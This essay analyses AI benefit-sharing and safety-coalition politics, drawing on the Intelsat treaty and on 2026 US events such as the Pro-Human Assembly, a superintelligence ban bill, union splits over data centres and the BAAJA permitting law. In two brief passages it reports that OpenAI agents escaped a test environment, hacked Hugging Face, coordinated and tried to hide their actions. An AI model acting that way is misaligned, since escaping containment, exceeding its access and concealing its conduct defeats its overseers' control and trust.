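In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. But it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it needed other countries to build or permit ground stations. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 60%. Comsat, a private company that Congress had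 created, cast the American votes and managed the system.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) let the other members keep some influence. On fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellites, the United States, as the largest member, needed support from others with at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days of deadlock, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them, which kept the American share above half.

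The agreement also set a timetable for replacing itself. The governing committee had to recommend permanent terms by January 1, 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of that report. The parties aimed to have the permanent terms in force by January 1, 1970. Whatever their form, the permanent terms had to be open to every member of the world telecommunications union, protect what members had invested, and give all of them a chance to influence policy.

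The talks opened on time in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who attended for the White House, recalled in an interview for Comsat History that the head of the American delegation had expected to finish in one meeting, but the talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that became the basis for the final text, which opened for signature in August 1971. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), the agreement came into force on February 12, 1973, three years late.

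| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | About 60%, never less than half | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
| Management | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under an agreed procedure |

The United States gave up control roughly as it had expected to when it signed. This was a success for deferral, but the parties had postponed deciding who would be in charge of Intelsat, while agreeing early on how to divide the money. Under the 1964 agreement, members owned the satellites in proportion to their share of the cost, which they estimated at $200 million. When bids were equally good, the managers also had to try to spread contracts among member countries in roughly the same proportions.

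The old terms also stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States kept its voting majority for as long as new terms were delayed. A similar AI agreement could remove this incentive to stall by automatically reducing the leading country's share of the votes once the deadline passed.

Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have higher stakes and more military uses than satellites did, and that governments were more involved in satellites than they have been in AI. It adds that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which would give those allies more leverage when the terms came up for renewal. For instance, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips.

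Two other differences seem more serious. First, Intelsat was an agreement among friendly countries. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and armed forces set up their own satellites, so Intelsat never had to divide a military advantage or reassure an enemy. Second, owning communications satellites for five years could not make a country strong enough to ignore its partners when the agreement was due to be renegotiated. AGI could make a country that strong before the renegotiation.

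Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tries to address this danger. It draws on Intelsat, but would give one international project a monopoly on developing AGI and make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The monopoly would end the race among the project's members, but deciding at the start who controls the project would become much more important. Intelsat could safely leave that question for later.

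### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have endorsed benefit sharing many times without saying who owes what. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists shared benefits among its principles. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI governance and to discuss voluntary ways to pay for AI skills and equipment in developing countries.

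India hosted the next large summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which calls for wider access to AI through voluntary, non-binding initiatives. At the summit, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power, with a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions. That target is less than 50 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries.

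Earlier pledges were smaller. Dennis and colleagues report that the United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI in developing countries, and that Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners pledged about the same amount for Africa in 2023. The US export bank approved nearly $8 million between 2020 and 2023 to help foreign buyers pay for American AI.

These pledges don't require any country to slow its own AI programme, so they are closer to foreign aid than to a trade for restraint. They are also much smaller than the gains at stake. The UN fund's target is about 1% of what NVIDIA now earns in a year, whereas in Tan's model rivals stop racing only when the loser can count on nearly half of the gains.

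## Whether AI safety coalitions can leave distribution aside

Governments that trade restraint for a share of AI's gains have to agree on the shares, but people who only want to stop something may not have to. For example, a farmer who would lose a field to a new motorway and a birdwatcher who would lose a marsh can oppose the motorway together without caring what the government does with the money it saves.

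Suppose a union would lose 10 from a dangerous AI system, a church 20 and a safety group 30, and each would lose 5 by campaigning against it. If they can stop it together, all three have a reason to join a blocking coalition, however much they disagree about everything else. Success would only prevent losses, so they would have no gains to divide.

A building coalition has to create something and pay for it. Suppose the same three groups run a public AI fund with 60 to spend, and any two can outvote the third. An equal split gives each group 20, but the union and the church can vote to take 30 each. The safety group can then offer the union 35 and keep 25, and the church can respond by offering the safety group 30 and keeping 30. However the money is divided, two of the three groups can find another division that both prefer. To settle on one, they need a rule that a simple majority can't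 overturn.

A blocking coalition can still break up if someone who profits from the project buys off one of its members. The union loses 10 if the AI system goes ahead, so a developer could win its support by offering jobs worth slightly more than 10, even though the church and the safety group would lose a combined 50.

| What the coalition wants | What its members have to agree on | Whether they can leave shares aside |
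|---|---|---|
| A ban on a system that nobody sells yet | What counts as that system | Yes |
| A pause on advanced AI | When the pause ends and who may resume | Until it ends |
| A halt to data centres | What happens to the people who build them | Only without those people |
| A public fund or a building programme | Who pays and who benefits | No |

American politics in 2026 offers a test of most of these predictions.

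### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, several hundred people gathered in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI had recently disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had then resigned over safety fears, and leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development.

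The speakers Curi (2026) listed in *Scoop* before the event would agree on very little else. They included Senator Bernie Sanders; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's White House strategist; the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn; the head of a teachers' union; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; and a mother whose son killed himself after talking to a chatbot.

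The coalition's members agreed on what they opposed. The preamble to Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) describes a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decisions, and introduces the coalition as those who reject that path. Organisations that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) range from the Progressive Democrats of America to the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration opposes concentrated power, but conservatives and socialists can both support that without agreeing on taxes.

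Sanders and Bannon disagreed as soon as they turned to methods. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted executive action, because Congress would take too long. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips. That might make Xi less willing to sign a treaty, though Bannon's side could argue that the pressure would help.

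The Assembly fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because a politician risks much less by speaking at a one-day event than by voting for a law that would anger donors.

### The superintelligence ban

Eight days later, Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to release advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

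The ban leaves almost nothing to divide because nobody earns a wage from selling superintelligence yet, although investors would lose the profits they expect from it. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

The pause is different because it is temporary. Once the department started approving systems, its decisions would affect which companies made money, and companies waiting for approval would lobby it hard. The bill therefore defers part of the distribution question to an agency. This is safer than leaving it to nobody, but it still gives the best-connected companies time to prepare.

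Sanders had proposed a 50% public stake in AI companies in a separate bill, so a Republican who opposes public ownership can still vote for the ban.

The main objection from Republican leaders was about distribution between countries. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes this will think a pause by one country helps its rival. Leaving distribution out of an American bill doesn't answer that objection, though the treaty Sanders wants might.

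### Whether extinction warnings help the industry

Members of a blocking coalition have to agree that there is something to block, and part of the left doubts that there is. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this case against extinction warnings and describe AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. Other critics worry that talk of extinction distracts from surveillance, pollution and the poor conditions of data workers in developing countries.

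Leigh Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, replies from another part of the left. Phillips argues that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is that wolves exist and false alarms make people slow to respond to them. Phillips also points out that many of those giving warnings have little to gain from AI sales. The governor of the Bank of England, for example, has warned about risks to banks' systems.

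A warning that helps a company can still be true. The autocomplete description is also hard to reconcile with agents that broke out of a test environment, worked together and tried to hide what they had done. The critics have a stronger case when they suspect companies' motives. Strict testing rules might protect the public but also keep out smaller competitors that can't afford the tests, so it matters who writes the rules.

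This dispute limits how large a coalition based on extinction risk alone can become. In International Viewpoint's *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), written in late September, Dan La Botz saw no mass public response to that risk, but he did see many local protests against data centres, which raise residents' electricity bills and use a lot of water.

### Why unions disagree about data centres

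Opposing data centres is also a blocking campaign, but it would take work away from some of the people whose support it needs. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and came to more than $133 billion over two years. Excluding data centres, private nonresidential construction spending in June was almost 8% lower than a year earlier. In Northern Virginia, one electricians' union local has gained many more working hours and taken on hundreds of apprentices.

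AI companies have helped win these allies by giving contracts to union labour. In March, OpenAI announced a training partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions. Unions that build data centres have in turn fought state and national attempts to halt construction. This is the buyout that the example predicts, although the unions would describe it as finding work for their members.

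An electrician who wanted to slow AI would have little reason to refuse a job building a data centre. The electrician would lose the wages, and someone else would probably build it anyway. Refusing could work only if a large group of workers did it, and most of the jobs they saved might belong to people in other unions.

Office workers have much more to fear. Tyler Turner, who leads a union of office and professional employees, argued in September that all of labour should oppose data centres because of the technology they make possible. The American Federation of Teachers is in between. Its president, Randi Weingarten, spoke for AI safety before the Assembly, but she opposes a national halt to data centre construction. The union also trains teachers with money and help from AI companies.

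The unions could try to agree on a division. For example, a 1% levy on that $133 billion would have raised $1.33 billion, enough to give 66,500 laid-off workers $20,000 each. If AI displaced a million people, each would get only $1,330. Builders would also have to accept a levy that might reduce their work, and the unions would have to decide who counted as displaced by AI. The unions can't support or oppose data centres together without settling these questions.

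Construction unions have been promised later benefits before. When progressives proposed a Green New Deal in 2019, the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, replied that the plan "makes promises that are not achievable or realistic", according to Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026). In 2021, Joe Biden cancelled the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which the construction unions had backed. These unions would probably respond much as the AFL-CIO did if a safety campaign asked them to give up data centre work in return for an unspecified share of AI's gains.

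### The fight over the permitting law

These divisions mattered in November, when Congress took up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The law speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Its supporters included construction unions, clean energy companies, the oil industry and the White House, while many environmental and tribal groups opposed it.

Opponents called BAAJA a data centre bill. The dockworkers' union, ILWU (2026), objected in a letter that it would tighten deadlines for environmental reviews, allow data centres on public land and stop courts from halting a project solely because its review broke the law. The letter mentions rivers, water supplies and energy costs, but not AI taking dockworkers' jobs. Brad Johnson (2026) does claim, in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*, that faster data centre construction threatens millions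 of jobs, and he lists unions of flight attendants, nurses, teachers and public employees among the opponents.

In its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The institute said the bill would weaken local, state and tribal control in return for token protection from higher electricity bills. This complaint is partly about distribution, since nearby residents would bear costs while the companies took the profits.

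On November 30, protesters blocked the entrance to the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Police arrested 23 of them, according to the protesters' release, *23 Arrested in Somber Civil Disobedience Urging Hakeem Jeffries to Stop BAAJA*. Jeffries opposed the bill the next day, but it passed, and Trump signed it on December 3.

The winning side was a building coalition that didn't put off the question of who would benefit. Construction workers expected jobs, and developers of solar farms and gas pipelines expected faster permits. The law left open which kind of energy would gain more. Its Democratic sponsors were betting that clean energy would win a fair contest because, as Senator Martin Heinrich put it, "clean is cheap and cheap wins in the marketplace" (quoted in Doktor Zoom, 2026, *Republicans Pass BAAJA Energy ‘Reform’ Bill For Hakeem Jeffries To Unf*ck*).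 The oil industry presumably made the opposite bet. This veil of uncertainty helped rivals agree on a common rule, although neither side had promised the other a share.

The vote also divided the Assembly's speakers. The opponents' campaign, No Dirty Data Center Deal, lists Blackburn but not Sanders among the senators who voted to advance the bill by 70 to 27 on November 16. The two could share a programme about keeping humans in charge of AI, but they disagreed about a bill that affects where companies build AI and who profits. Permitting also affects pipelines and power lines, so AI was not the only reason for their votes.

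### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence tests whether competitors can leave distribution aside. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. None of the terms Open Magazine listed in September gives the public or other countries a share of the gains.

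The companies could leave distribution out because these terms hardly affect who earns what. Each company pays for its own safety team and auditor, which costs very little compared with its revenue. If the cost is about the same for everyone, the leading company keeps its lead.

An agreement to pause would be much harder to reach without discussing money. If the leading company stopped for six months while its rivals caught up, it could lose customers worth billions of dollars, and it would want something in return. Even a pause that applied to everyone would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. The accord is therefore good evidence that rivals can accept cheap safety measures without discussing how to divide the gains, but little evidence about expensive ones.

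### A narrow agenda or a broad one

Campaigners for AI safety have to decide how much to say about jobs and ownership. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group with a narrow agenda that works with both parties (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules, and slow or block models that could cause a catastrophe. It expects AI to bring growth that "lets everyone share in the prosperity", but its announcement includes no policy to make that happen.

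Deferring distribution questions keeps people like Blackburn and Sanders on the same side. A catastrophe would also leave no gains to share, so it makes sense to prevent one before arguing about money. But a narrow agenda suits Anthropic's shareholders too, since testing rules cost them much less than a large public stake would. It also leaves ownership as it is, and workers may have less power to demand a share later.

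Casar wants Democrats to be "AI populists" who stand with people expecting AI to enrich a few billionaires and make millions of Americans poorer. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) quotes the phrase from an interview earlier that year. The tunnel effect is unlikely to keep people who expect this outcome patient. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations that the Future of Life Institute's Anthony Aguirre helped found, also combines safety with the question of who "captures the value" that AI generates.

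A broader agenda gives people a reason to care about AI policy even if they never think about extinction. It could also bring in unions if it offered them something specific. But conservatives who joined to protect children or religious life may leave if the programme includes new taxes or public ownership. Companies could also use money to bargain with campaigners. They can't easily offer a partial ban on superintelligence, but they can offer a larger fund in exchange for weaker testing rules, as critics of public equity stakes already fear.

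### The midterms and the polls

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. AI Now's statement treats the result as a rejection of the AI buildout, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis from the AI publication Transformer, found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly. This is encouraging for safety campaigners, but a good year for Democrats probably helped them, and their success doesn't show whether a narrow agenda works better than a broad one.

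The ballot measures are more useful because they dealt directly with AI construction. Mills Rodrigo reports that measures against data centres succeeded, and cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Voters could support these measures because of noise, electricity bills, fear for their jobs or fear of superintelligence, without agreeing on which mattered most. The results are a success for blocking coalitions, but they provide little evidence about whether the same voters would agree on how to spend a tax on AI profits.

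Older surveys allow a more direct comparison of support for the two agendas. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% of Americans put safety rules ahead of speed, while in 2017 only 48% supported a basic income for workers displaced by AI. The surveys are eight years apart and a basic income is only one way to share gains, so the gap could be smaller now. Still, the gap suggests that a safety bill could lose votes if it included a specific payment. It would probably lose fewer if companies paid rather than taxpayers, since most supporters of the basic income wanted companies to fund it.

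Public agreement also doesn't guarantee that Congress will act. Before the election, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Protesters were willing to risk arrest over data centres, while most of the 80% who want safety rules will never call their representative about them. Campaigners may therefore need the support of people who care about household bills and jobs, even if legislation confined to safety is easier to pass.

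Separate bills, like the two from Sanders, let each issue attract its own supporters. A conservative can help pass the ban and then vote against the public stake. But if the ban passes first, its conservative supporters have no reason to help with the stake, and workers who joined for both will have helped pass the ban without getting a share. Unions could protect themselves by asking for a binding rule on jobs or ownership before they campaign for the ban, though some of the ban's other supporters might then leave.
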